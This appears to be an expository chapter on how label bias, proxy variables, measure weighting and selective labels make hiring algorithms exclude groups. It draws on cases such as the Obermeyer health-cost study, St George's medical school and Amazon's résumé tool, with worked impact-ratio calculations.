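A measure can have discriminant validity and still be related to sex or race, because the construct it measures may itself be related to them. For example, income differs by race in the United States, so a measure of socioeconomic status that showed no racial difference would be suspect. An employer therefore has to ask how large a gap a sound measure would show, and often it will not know.

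Consequential validity is the most unusual item on the list, since a measurement can be accurate and still do harm. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a kitchen designer who sets the height of a counter by the owner's standing height. The measurement may be perfect, but the counter is useless to an owner who uses a wheelchair. It matters little to an employer whether the measurement is invalid or the designer validly measured the wrong quantity, because either way somebody has to check whom the measure will exclude. Of the seven questions, this one comes closest to detecting a value failure, because a review score could accurately measure fit with Strategeion's veterans and do well on the other six.

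### How a small error in the label excludes people

Label bias occurs when an error in the records makes one group look worse than another of equal merit, as when managers underrate disabled staff. Even a small error can exclude many people. Suppose two groups have equal merit and the ratings in each follow a bell curve, but supervisors rate everyone in one group 0.3 standard deviations too low. The standard deviation measures how spread out the ratings are, and about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the error would be 3 points.

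If the employer sets the cut-off so that the top 20% of the correctly rated group pass, the cut-off is 0.84 standard deviations above that group's average. A person in the underrated group has to be 1.14 standard deviations above average to get the same rating. Writing $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$, the share who pass is

$$1-\Phi(0.84+0.3)\approx 0.127.$$

So 12.7% of the underrated group pass instead of 20%, which means that more than a third of those who should have passed do not. The impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, is 0.127/0.20, or about 0.63. The ratio falls as the employer becomes more selective. With the same error, it is 0.76 when half of the correctly rated group pass, and 0.52 when only the top 5% do.

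Random errors do much less harm than errors that consistently disadvantage one group. Gottfredson notes that if two measures capture the same kind of performance but one is less reliable, researchers with enough data will choose the same hiring tests with either. When a supervisor's ratings are erratic for everyone, the errors average out over many employees, but more data makes it easier for a computer to learn the bias of a supervisor who always rates one group 3 points too low.

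This calculation assumes that the model's scores match the ratings exactly. A real model predicts ratings imperfectly, and the effect depends on whether its features reveal which group people belong to. If they reveal nothing, the model cannot mark down the underrated group, and both groups pass at the same rate. If names, colleges and career histories reveal the group almost perfectly, the model can learn the full penalty of 0.3. But its scores are less spread out than the ratings, because it cannot predict most of the variation between employees, so the same penalty moves people further down the list. If $r$ is the correlation between scores and ratings within each group, the gap in the scores is $0.3/r$ standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, the gap doubles to 0.6. The impact ratio then falls to 0.37, and only 7.5% of the underrated group pass, far fewer than would pass on the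 supervisors' ratings themselves.

### Health-care costs as a measure of need

The clearest measured case of label bias comes from health care. US health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use software to help choose them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the inputs, target and scores of one widely used tool for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

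The tool was supposed to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year. It did not use race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, so an ordinary accuracy check would have found nothing wrong. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995.

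The researchers then compared the scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same scores. This was because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and childcare made it harder for poorer patients to get care, and that distrust of doctors and doctors' prejudices may also have contributed.

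To find out how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at that cutoff were equally sick. The Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No actual model produced that second figure. The researchers also trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, changing only the label each was trained to predict, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

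| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A manager could have defended any of the three measures as a sensible way to find patients who would benefit. The choice among them changed what the model captured by a few percentage points but nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

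Doctors made the final decisions about who joined the program, but they corrected only a small part of the error. The group they enrolled was 19.2% Black. Random choice among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%. This result is discouraging for anyone who relies on human review to catch a bad target.

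The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and tested it with the manufacturer, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This count may miss some remaining bias, because a condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, and people who get less care also get fewer diagnoses.

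Generalizing from health care, *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that an algorithm that predicts a badly measured proxy can reproduce and scale up racial bias, and that this is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. Obermeyer and colleagues say this could happen in hiring, where algorithms predict past employment decisions or supervisors' ratings. The bias is probably harder to detect there than in health care. The health researchers could compare costs with blood tests and diagnoses, but an employer that doubts its supervisors' ratings often has no other record of who did good work.

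### Better labels or more data?

People who worry about biased AI often recommend collecting more data on underrepresented groups. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested whether missing data does as much harm as biased labels. They altered the training records in seven standard datasets, on subjects from income and credit to chest X-rays. In some runs they removed members of the disadvantaged group. In others they kept everyone but changed some of that group's positive labels, such as "employed", to negative ones. They then tested each model on unaltered records.

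The table gives three of their results. Each number is the gap between the two groups in the share of truly positive cases that the model classified as positive, so zero means equal treatment by this standard.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | No damage | 80% of the group removed | 20% of its positive labels changed | 80% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
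| Chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Employment, ethnic minorities | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Removing most of the group made little difference, while changing a fifth of its positive labels more than doubled the gap on the income data. Ceccon and colleagues explain that the employment data was much less affected because its features reveal little about a person's ethnicity. By contrast, a model can work out sex almost perfectly from the X-rays and fairly easily from the income data. This matches the arithmetic above, in which a model can penalize a group only if it can recognize it.

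The researchers also found that once a fifth of the positive labels were wrong, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training altogether sometimes gave a smaller gap than including it. The evidence for this is weak. Excluding the group gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, but in five of those six the difference was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

The main result is more solid but has limits. The "undamaged" records may contain biases, and the researchers chose how many labels to change without knowing how many are wrong in real data. More importantly, missing data should matter more when members of a group show their merit in different ways. A model trained without examples of successful employees like Hara cannot learn what their résumés look like, however accurate its labels are. Still, the study shows that an employer cannot repair biased ratings by collecting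 more of the same kind.

### Weighting measures that are all legitimate

An employer can shut out a group through the weights it gives its measures, even if each measure is accurate and relevant to the job. Suppose a company scores applicants on a written test and a structured interview, and the two scores are uncorrelated. One group scores on average 1.0 standard deviation lower than the other on the test, but only 0.1 lower in the interview, and both gaps are real.

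Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights, $d_1$ and $d_2$ the gaps on the two measures, and $\rho$ the correlation between the measures within each group. If both measures have a standard deviation of 1, the gap in the combined score, in standard deviations of that score, is

$$D=\frac{w_1d_1+w_2d_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2+2\rho w_1w_2}}.$$

The numerator is the weighted sum of the two gaps, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the combined score. If the top 20% of the higher-scoring group pass, a share $1-\Phi(0.84+D)$ of the other group passes.

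| Weight on test / interview | Gap in combined score | Lower-scoring group's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 1.00 | 3.2% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.78 | 5.3% | 0.26 |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.49 | 9.2% | 0.46 |

The lower-scoring group's chances nearly triple between the first row and the last, although the company uses the same two measures in every row. If its only stated goal is to find "strong all-round candidates", that goal doesn't favor one row over another.

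In the middle row, where the weights are equal, the gap is 0.78, which is larger than 0.55, the average of the two separate gaps. People who do very well on one measure are often ordinary on the other, so combined scores vary less than the separate scores do, and any given difference between the groups is larger relative to that spread. For the same reason, giving the interview a weight of 0.1 leaves the gap at 1.0, the same as with the test alone, so it does not help the lower-scoring group. To reach an impact ratio of 0.8, the company would have to cut the weight on the test to about 0.05. When the measures correlate positively, the combined gap is smaller. With equal weights and a correlation of 0.3, for example, it is 0.68.

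The weights a company writes down may also differ from the weights it really uses. Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and interview scores, on a five-point scale, have one of 0.7. If the company adds the two scores, the test has about 21 times as much influence as the interview, although the company believes it weights them equally. The formula works as intended only after the company puts both measures on the same scale.

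### Weighting the parts of job performance

A model trained on data about past employees gives tests and interviews whatever weights best predict the target. The employer still influences those weights through its definition of good performance, and that definition matters because the gaps between groups are larger on some parts of performance than on others.

McKay and McDaniel, in *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance* (2006), combined 97 studies of employees to see how the average difference between Black and White workers depends on what employers measure. The table gives some of their results. The last column, calculated from the gaps they found, shows what the impact ratio for Black workers would be if an employer could select directly on each measure and passed the top 20% of White workers.

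| Measure | Gap in favor of White workers (standard deviations) | Implied impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Job knowledge test | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Work sample (a test that simulates the job) | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Rating of overall performance | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Rating of core tasks | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Promotion | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Contextual performance | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Absence and lateness | 0.09 | 0.88 |

Contextual performance means useful behavior beyond a person's formal duties, such as helping colleagues. The overall rating is probably the easiest of these labels to find in a personnel file, and it has a larger gap than the ratings of either core tasks or contextual performance. This is partly because the figures come from different studies. Without one large set by the US Employment Service, the gap in overall ratings falls to 0.28.

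McKay and McDaniel found that gaps tended to be larger on measures that correlate more strongly with cognitive test scores. They discuss average differences in those scores, biased ratings and unequal opportunities as possible causes, but call this discussion largely speculative. As some evidence of biased ratings, they cite a 1985 review by Kraiger and Ford in which White and Black raters each gave higher average ratings to workers of their own race. But the overall gap was only slightly larger for subjective measures (0.28) than for objective ones (0.22), so prejudiced ratings are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Objective measures can also reflect unequal opportunities, as with the Saturday shift. All the figures describe people who already had jobs, and the gaps among applicants may differ.

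An employer can't tell from a performance gap alone how much of it is label bias. But defining good performance by job knowledge will usually exclude more Black applicants than defining it by core tasks and helpfulness.

Hattrup et al. (1997), in *The Effects of Varying Conceptualizations of Job-Performance on Adverse Impact*, examined how the definition of good work affects hiring. They used a computer simulation based on correlations from earlier research, and varied how much task performance and contextual performance counted in the definition. For each definition, they calculated the weights for the hiring tests, then the adverse impact, the percentage of minority applicants hired and the predicted performance. They describe approaches that both reduce adverse impact and raise total predicted performance, but a simulation can show only that such approaches are possible under its assumptions.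 Determining whether fairer weights usually lower performance requires evidence about particular jobs.

The definition of performance can affect which applicants are hired. In the earlier example of a written test and an interview, suppose the test has a correlation of 0.5 with task performance and 0.1 with contextual performance, while the interview has correlations of 0.1 and 0.3. Because the test and interview are uncorrelated, the best weight for each is the average of its correlations with the two parts of performance, weighted by how much each part counts. If task performance counts for 90% of good work, the test gets a weight of 0.46 and the interview 0.12, and the impact ratio is about 0.17. If task performance counts for only 20%, the weights are 0.18 and 0.26, and the impact ratio doubles to 0.34. A manager who decided how much helpfulness and other contextual performance should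 count would therefore change who gets hired without setting either weight directly, and perhaps without knowing it.

*FairTargetSim* lets users compare two definitions of a good employee. For each definition, the user sets five sliders for how much memory, speed, reasoning, attention and self-restraint matter. The program applies these weights to real cognitive test results, labels 100 high scorers as good employees, with some randomness, and trains a model to find similar people. It then shows how the two models differ in the sex, age, education and nationality of the people they select. The paper describes the differences as "stark" but gives almost no figures, and because users invent the weights, the program cannot show how much real employers' choices matter.

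Its makers also suggest ways for employers to define the target with real data. An employer could ask several managers whom they consider good, or combine sales, length of stay and time to promotion, and try different weights. This can reveal that a result depends on one manager's opinion, but it does not help if the managers share a prejudice. Suppose two managers each rate a group 0.3 standard deviations too low, and their ratings have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging the ratings removes some of the random error but none of the shared bias, so the gap grows to 0.35 standard deviations and the impact ratio falls from 0.63 to 0.59.

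## Learning merit from people already selected

An employer that trusts none of its measures of merit may instead ask an AI system to find more people like its best staff, as Strategeion did with a few dozen résumés. This method still relies on a definition of merit, the one used by whoever originally chose those employees.

### What resemblance measures

Take a model that compares the people a company hired with everyone who applied. For any set of recorded features $x$, Bayes' rule gives

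$$\frac{P(x\mid \text{hired})}{P(x\mid \text{applied})}=\frac{P(\text{hired}\mid x)}{P(\text{hired})}.$$

The left side is how much more common $x$ is among the people hired than among all applicants, which is one way to define resemblance. The right side is the company's past hiring rate for applicants with $x$, divided by its overall hiring rate. Ranking applicants by resemblance is therefore the same as ranking them by how often the company hired people like them in the past, and the formula does not include how well anyone worked.

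Say a company hired 100 of its last 1,000 applicants. It hired 30 of the 100 who had rowed at university and 70 of the other 900. Rowers make up 10% of applicants but 30% of the people hired, so the model treats rowing as a strong sign of merit, even if the rowers turned out to be no better at the job.

Comparing good staff with poor staff, as Strategeion did, takes performance into account, but only among people the company had already hired. The comparison gives no weight to anything all the staff share, even if it is necessary, and it includes no examples of the kinds of people the company never hired.

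In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) mention an audit that found a résumé screener gave the most credit for being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse. They suggest that a model may favor lacrosse players because social class or cultural fit helped people get hired in the past.

### Why deleting sex or race does not prevent it

A developer who notices such a pattern may delete the column for sex or race. But a model can pick up the same bias from other hints, as Korinek and Balwit's example of Ted showed, and a résumé contains many such hints.

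Each hint can be weak. If a phrase appears on 60% of men's résumés and 40% of women's, guessing an applicant's sex from that phrase alone would be right 60% of the time. With 11 such phrases, guessing the sex that most of them point to would be right 75% of the time, and with 51 phrases about 93%. These figures assume that the phrases are independent, but real ones overlap, so it would take more of them to reach the same accuracy. The computer never has to guess explicitly, because small weights on many phrases add up to the same penalty.

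A proxy for a trait can predict selection decisions better than the trait does. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to the UK's 28 medical schools in 1990. Applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted than others, after allowing for education and some other differences. Having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. A developer who trained a model on those decisions and deleted only ethnic origin would have left the stronger predictor, surname, in the data.

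### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's in London, began writing a program to do the first screening of applications, to save time and make the choices more consistent. He was an admissions assessor himself, and IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* recounts that he studied how he and his colleagues chose. The school rejected about three-quarters of applicants at this stage and offered places to about 70% of those it interviewed. In 1979 the program and the assessors graded the same applicants and agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

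The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost an average of three points because of their sex.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, found this out by chance in November 1986, when he passed an office where an administrator, William Evans, was processing applications. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls asking Evans to change one applicant's sex and race on the screen. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, enough for an interview, but 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference matches the sum of the two penalties.

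Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of discrimination. The commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven, according to Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988). *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reported that up to 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview because of their sex or race. The school offered places to three people it had rejected.

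According to the editorial, Franglen analyzed how the staff chose, wrote the program accordingly and modified it until its grades matched theirs. Later accounts often present this instead as an early case of machine learning. Eticas Foundation's *St. George's Hospital Medical School racial and sexual discrimination*, for example, describes a program trained on a data set of past screenings. Because Franglen wrote the program himself, people could find the penalties in it, and some did. Evans raised the matter in 1984, and Collier writes that his manager told him to keep it confidential. Collier also writes that a senior committee had reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Younge's *Figure it out* (1995) reports that the school maintained it had no idea the program used race.

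The editorial concluded that the program only reflected existing bias. That is plausible given how Franglen built it, but the high rate of agreement can't prove it. Disagreement in 5 to 10% of cases would mean 100 to 200 applicants a year, more than the 60 who may have lost an interview.

A count of students would not have exposed the program either. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge explains that 37% of the non-Caucasian entrants had come through clearing, compared with 11% of the Caucasian entrants. Clearing fills leftover places once exam results are out, so these students got in on their grades and bypassed the program.

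### Amazon's résumé tool

Amazon's tool did use machine learning, but much less about it is on record. Nearly everything people repeat about it comes from one news report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources.

According to those sources, a team in Edinburgh began building the tool in 2014 and made 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models gave candidates one to five stars, using about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. They learned to give little weight to skills that most IT applicants had, such as writing code, as expected of a method that looks for differences. Instead they favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They also marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's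 chess club captain".

The usual explanation, that the models learned from ten years of résumés that came mostly from men, can't fully account for the penalty on the word "women's." If the models predicted who got hired, and Amazon had hired women as readily as men, the word would not have helped the prediction, however few women applied. The penalty could have come from records in which women did worse, or from a model that scored how typical each résumé was, because "women's" is unusual in résumés written mostly by men. Dastin does not report what the models predicted, so nobody outside Amazon can tell which happened. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, gives the second explanation and argues that selecting résumés for their likeness to past ones is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

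Dastin's report is also less clear-cut than the common claim that Amazon hired with the tool and scrapped it because it discriminated. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* gives a version of that claim. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The report does not show that any woman lost a job because of the tool. Amazon noticed the bias in 2015 and made the tool neutral to the particular terms involved, but the tool could still have discriminated through other proxies. The company disbanded the team only by early 2017, after executives lost hope in the project. By then the tool was also recommending unqualified people, and its results were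 almost random.

Evil HR Lady's *Why Is Amazon Encouraging Recruiters to Resign?* (2022) describes another attempt by Amazon, a newer tool that picked applicants who resembled high-performing current employees. It quotes an internal Amazon paper from 2021, obtained by the news site Recode, which stated that the tool was about as precise as the manual process and was "not evidencing adverse impact". If true, this is a clear improvement, but precision doesn't measure how many good applicants both the recruiters and the tool would turn away.

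### Outcomes that nobody sees

An employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, so it has outcomes only for the people it selected. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The employer wants to know $E[Y\mid X]$, the average performance $Y$ of all applicants with recorded features $X$. From its records, it can estimate only $E[Y\mid X,S=1]$, the average among those it selected ($S=1$). The two can differ when the person who made the selection knew something missing from the records, such as how an interview went.

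*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires only women who interview badly. Suppose that men and women with the same résumé are equally likely to perform at 60, 70 or 80, and that the interview reveals each applicant's level. The manager hires the men who would perform at 70 or 80 and the women who would perform at 60. A model trained on the staff then predicts that men with this résumé will perform at 75 and women at 60, although the true average for all applicants with this résumé is 70 for both sexes.

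Prejudice can also push the estimate the other way. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers a manager who sets a higher bar for Black applicants. With the same numbers, this manager might hire white applicants at 70 or 80 but Black applicants only at 80. A model trained on these employees would overestimate Black applicants and recommend more of them, and the effect would grow with the manager's bias. The effect depends on an accurate record of how people performed after they were hired. If the same manager also writes the performance reviews, or if the model predicts the hiring decision itself, the effect may disappear or reverse. An employer therefore cannot tell which group a model trained on its records would overestimate without knowing how its managers chose whom to hire.

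Statisticians have not found a general way around this. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only partial answers for cases where the human decision-maker saw more than the records contain. It obtains exact answers by assuming that selection was unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded features, and that every kind of person had some chance of being selected. An employer that has never hired anyone with a history like Hara's does not meet the second assumption.

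### Interviewing people in order to learn about them

An employer can collect some of the missing outcomes instead of estimating them. Li and colleagues tested this idea on the records of a large US company, which received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. At the first stage, recruiters rejected 95% of applicants without meeting them, using the information in an online form. Of the interviews that followed, 90% did not lead to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires.

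Li and colleagues compared the recruiters with two algorithms. The first, a supervised model, predicts how likely the firm is to hire a person it interviews. It is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, with a penalty (the LASSO) that removes features of little use. The researchers trained it on the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017. Given one interviewee the firm had hired and one it had not, the model scored the hired person higher 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

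They then ran the model on the applications from 2018 and 2019, in rounds of 100. After each round, they added the results of the people it had picked to the training data and retrained it. The model's selections took no account of how much it could learn from picking someone.

The second algorithm does. It belongs to a family of methods for bandit problems, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), in which a gambler has to decide between playing the machine with the best record and trying others to find out what they pay. It scores each applicant by the upper confidence bound (UCB), an optimistic estimate of how good the applicant might be:

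$$\text{score}(x)=\hat{E}[Y\mid x]+\alpha B(x),\qquad B(x)=\sqrt{(x-\bar{x})'V^{-1}(x-\bar{x})}.$$

The first term is the predicted chance of being hired. $B(x)$ is a bonus for being unusual. It grows as the applicant's features get further from the average $\bar{x}$, especially on features that have varied little in the training data. $V$ records how much the features have varied. The researchers set $\alpha$, the weight on the bonus, at 1.96.

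Two invented candidates, Ruth and Tomas, illustrate the rule. Ruth went straight to university, like 950 of the firm's 1,000 past interviewees. Tomas started at a community college, like the other 50. The model estimates a 30% chance of being hired for Ruth and 20% for Tomas, so a supervised system interviews Ruth. With educational route as the only feature, the bonus is 0.007 for Ruth and 0.138 for Tomas. Her score is $0.30+1.96\times0.007\approx0.31$ and his is $0.20+1.96\times0.138\approx0.47$, so the exploration rule interviews Tomas.

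The rule doesn't give unfamiliar candidates a permanent advantage. Suppose the firm interviews 450 more people from community colleges. The bonus for such candidates shrinks to 0.036, while Ruth's rises slightly to 0.019. If the firm hired only a fifth of them, the next candidate like Tomas scores 0.27 and the next like Ruth scores 0.34, so the one like Ruth goes first. If the firm hired them more often than people like Ruth, they stay ahead because of their record.

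The table shows the people each method chose in 2018 and 2019, when all three had the same number of interviews to give.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic | Asian | White | Women | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 13.3% | 58.2% | 28.5% | 34% | |
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 56.8% | 33.8% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 55.5% | 40.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploration rule | 24.3% | 42.6% | 33.0% | 38% | 27% |

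The supervised model more than halved the Black and Hispanic share of interviews but raised women's share, so the same method can help one underrepresented group and hurt another. Exploration raised the Black and Hispanic share of interviews well above their share of applicants, mostly by reducing the share of Asian applicants interviewed.

Both algorithms could use race and sex. When Li and colleagues removed these from the exploration rule, its choices became less varied. The Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14%, and the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. In the full version, being Asian lowered an applicant's bonus because it was so common. Without that information, Asian applicants' less common education and work histories made them look more distinctive. The blinded rule still chose more Black and Hispanic people than the recruiters did.

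### Three estimates of the missing outcomes

The last column gives estimates of the share hired, because the firm never interviewed most of the people the algorithms picked. Li and colleagues approached this selective labels problem in three ways.

The researchers first looked only at people the firm had interviewed. They built a model of the recruiters' preferences and compared its top quarter of interviewees with each algorithm's top quarter. Where the recruiters' model and the supervised model disagreed, the firm had hired 7% of the people favored only by the recruiters' model and 18% of those favored only by the supervised model. The figures were 6% and 20% when the recruiters' model was compared with the exploration rule. But recruiters may add value by screening out very weak applicants, who don't appear in this comparison because they were never interviewed.

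The second method, inverse propensity weighting, produced the figures in the table. If recruiters interview one in 20 applicants of a certain kind, each person interviewed represents 20 such applicants. The researchers weighted the known results accordingly to estimate how all of an algorithm's picks would have done. This works only if recruiters did not act on useful information missing from the data. Recruiters saw little that the data lacked, such as the name of a university when the data gave only its rank.

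For the third method, the researchers used the firm's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were much more lenient than others. If recruiters were good at spotting hidden quality, the strict ones should have passed better candidates, but they did not. This supports the second method.

The researchers also examined borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. The firm hired 8.5% of those with high exploration scores and 6.3% of those with low ones. For the supervised model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. These differences are about as large as their standard errors, so chance could easily have produced them. Borderline applicants are not the ones the algorithms score highest, so a smaller gap is expected among them. Still, the claim that the algorithms nearly triple the hiring rate depends on the second method and its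 assumptions.

### Being hired as a measure of quality

All three methods define a good applicant as one who would receive and accept an offer from the firm. Managers voted on candidates after grading them on technical skill, communication and cultural fit, so the target is the firm's own proxy for merit. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether algorithms can improve the firm's decisions by its own standard.

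The researchers had little data for checking that standard. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had a performance rating. In the small samples available, people whom recruiters were likely to interview got top ratings less often, while the algorithms' scores had weak or moderate positive relationships with ratings and promotions. The researchers warn that so few records may not be representative.

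Exploration therefore fills gaps in the algorithm's data but doesn't correct a bad target. If the panel at Strategeion would always reject people like Hara for lack of "fit", the algorithm would learn from a few interviews to stop sending them.

The comparison was also retrospective. If the exploration rule selected 50 theater majors but recruiters had interviewed only five, the algorithm could learn from only those five. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either algorithm learned much during the 16 months they tested, so their data show what an exploration rule would choose at first but not its long-run gains.

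### What happens over many rounds

Each round of selection supplies the records for the next, so some errors last longer than others. An employer that overrates a group discovers the mistake after hiring its members. But if an employer underrates a group and stops hiring from it, it collects no new evidence about that group, and the mistake can last for as long as the employer relies on its own records.

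Gaps between groups can arise even without any error. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) models two identical groups of equal size. Each person is either a "high" or a "low" type, and a college with places for less than half of them admits high types first, regardless of group. Those who attend are likely to be high types afterwards, and those who don't are less likely to be. The next generation starts with the types the last one ended with. One group sometimes pulls ahead by luck alone, especially when the groups are small. On average the gap closes again, but slowly if college makes a big difference to people's types.

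A made-up example shows why. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 members, the college has 50 places, and 60% of A and 40% of B are high types. A gets 30 places and B gets 20. If 90% of those who attend and 40% of those who don't end up as high types, then 55% of A and 50% of B will be high types in the next generation. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to five, and to about one a generation later.

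Pokharel and colleagues then give the leading group a slight extra advantage, such as better contacts might provide. In the example, if 45% of A's members who miss college become high types, instead of 40%, the gap now settles at about five points and stays there for as long as A leads. In their model, a lead that began by luck becomes permanent, even though the college selects fairly every time.

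These results generously assume that the college measures merit perfectly, has a fixed number of places and never discriminates. The researchers got similar results from simulations in which merit was a continuous score. They do not estimate how large the extra advantage is in any real society.

*Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models how much effort applicants make before selection. Its two groups have the same abilities and face the same rules, but one expects to gain less from being selected, as women might if they know they will be paid less for similar work. All applicants weigh the effort of competing against what being selected is worth to them, so some members of that group rationally try less hard.

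In the simplest version, everyone starts with the same ability. Suppose a place is worth between 0 and 100 units of effort to people in one group, evenly spread, and between 0 and 80 to people in a second group of equal size. If there are places for a fifth of all applicants, competition raises the effort needed to about 71 units. A place is worth that much to 29% of the first group but only 11% of the second, an impact ratio of 0.38. If there are places for half of the applicants, the effort needed falls to 44 and the ratio rises to 0.8. An employer would see a real difference in merit and might not realize that low expectations had caused it.

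The model assumes that applicants are rational and know how the competition works, and it takes their expectations as given. It covers a single round, which the researchers describe as one stage of a larger cycle. They also point out that the effect can be reversed, because people with few alternatives may value a university place or a loan more than others do.

In both models, the institution observes merit perfectly, which a real employer cannot do. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) drops that assumption and studies repeated selection when outcomes are visible only for the people accepted. Its algorithm predicts the missing outcomes, tracks the uncertainty of those predictions and uses both to limit unfairness. In three partly simulated settings, it performed nearly as well as an algorithm given every outcome. But it learns by making real decisions, which may be unacceptable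 when the stakes are high, according to the paper. An employer that can't experiment on applicants has to learn from its incomplete past records.

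## Counting hours, availability and usual ways of working as productivity

An employer's past records usually describe people who worked full-time, on site and with standard equipment, so a model trained on those records treats that way of working as the norm for a productive worker. It may therefore rate someone who works part-time, looks after a child or needs different equipment as unproductive, even if they do the work well.

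### Output per week and output per hour

Suppose worker A makes 10 units an hour for 40 hours a week, and worker B makes 12 an hour for 25 hours. A makes 400 units a week and B makes 300, so a screening model trained on accurate records of weekly output learns to rank people like A higher, while one trained on equally accurate records of hourly output learns to rank people like B higher.

Which unit is right depends on what an extra worker costs. Let $w$ be the hourly wage, $r$ the units made per hour and $h$ the weekly hours. Let $F$ be the weekly cost of employing one more person regardless of hours, such as a desk, a software license and a manager's time. Each unit then costs

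$$\frac{wh+F}{rh}=\frac{w}{r}+\frac{F}{rh}.$$

Hours matter only in the second term. The table shows the cost per unit if the wage is 20.

| Fixed weekly cost per worker | A's cost per unit | B's cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| 200 | 2.50 | 2.33 |
| 400 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 600 | 3.50 | 3.67 |

A is cheaper only if the fixed cost exceeds 400, which is half of A's weekly wages. Weekly output is also the right measure if the employer has one machine that two people can't share and needs as many units as possible from it. Hourly output is the right measure if the employer pays by the hour and can add hours by hiring someone else. For example, an employer that needs 1,200 units a week can get them from three people like A in 120 hours or from four people like B in 100.

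Hourly output can mislead too. B might slow down over a longer day, or might be fast partly because full-time colleagues deal with customers who call after B goes home. An employer that switches to measuring hourly output should count that help as part of the colleagues' work.

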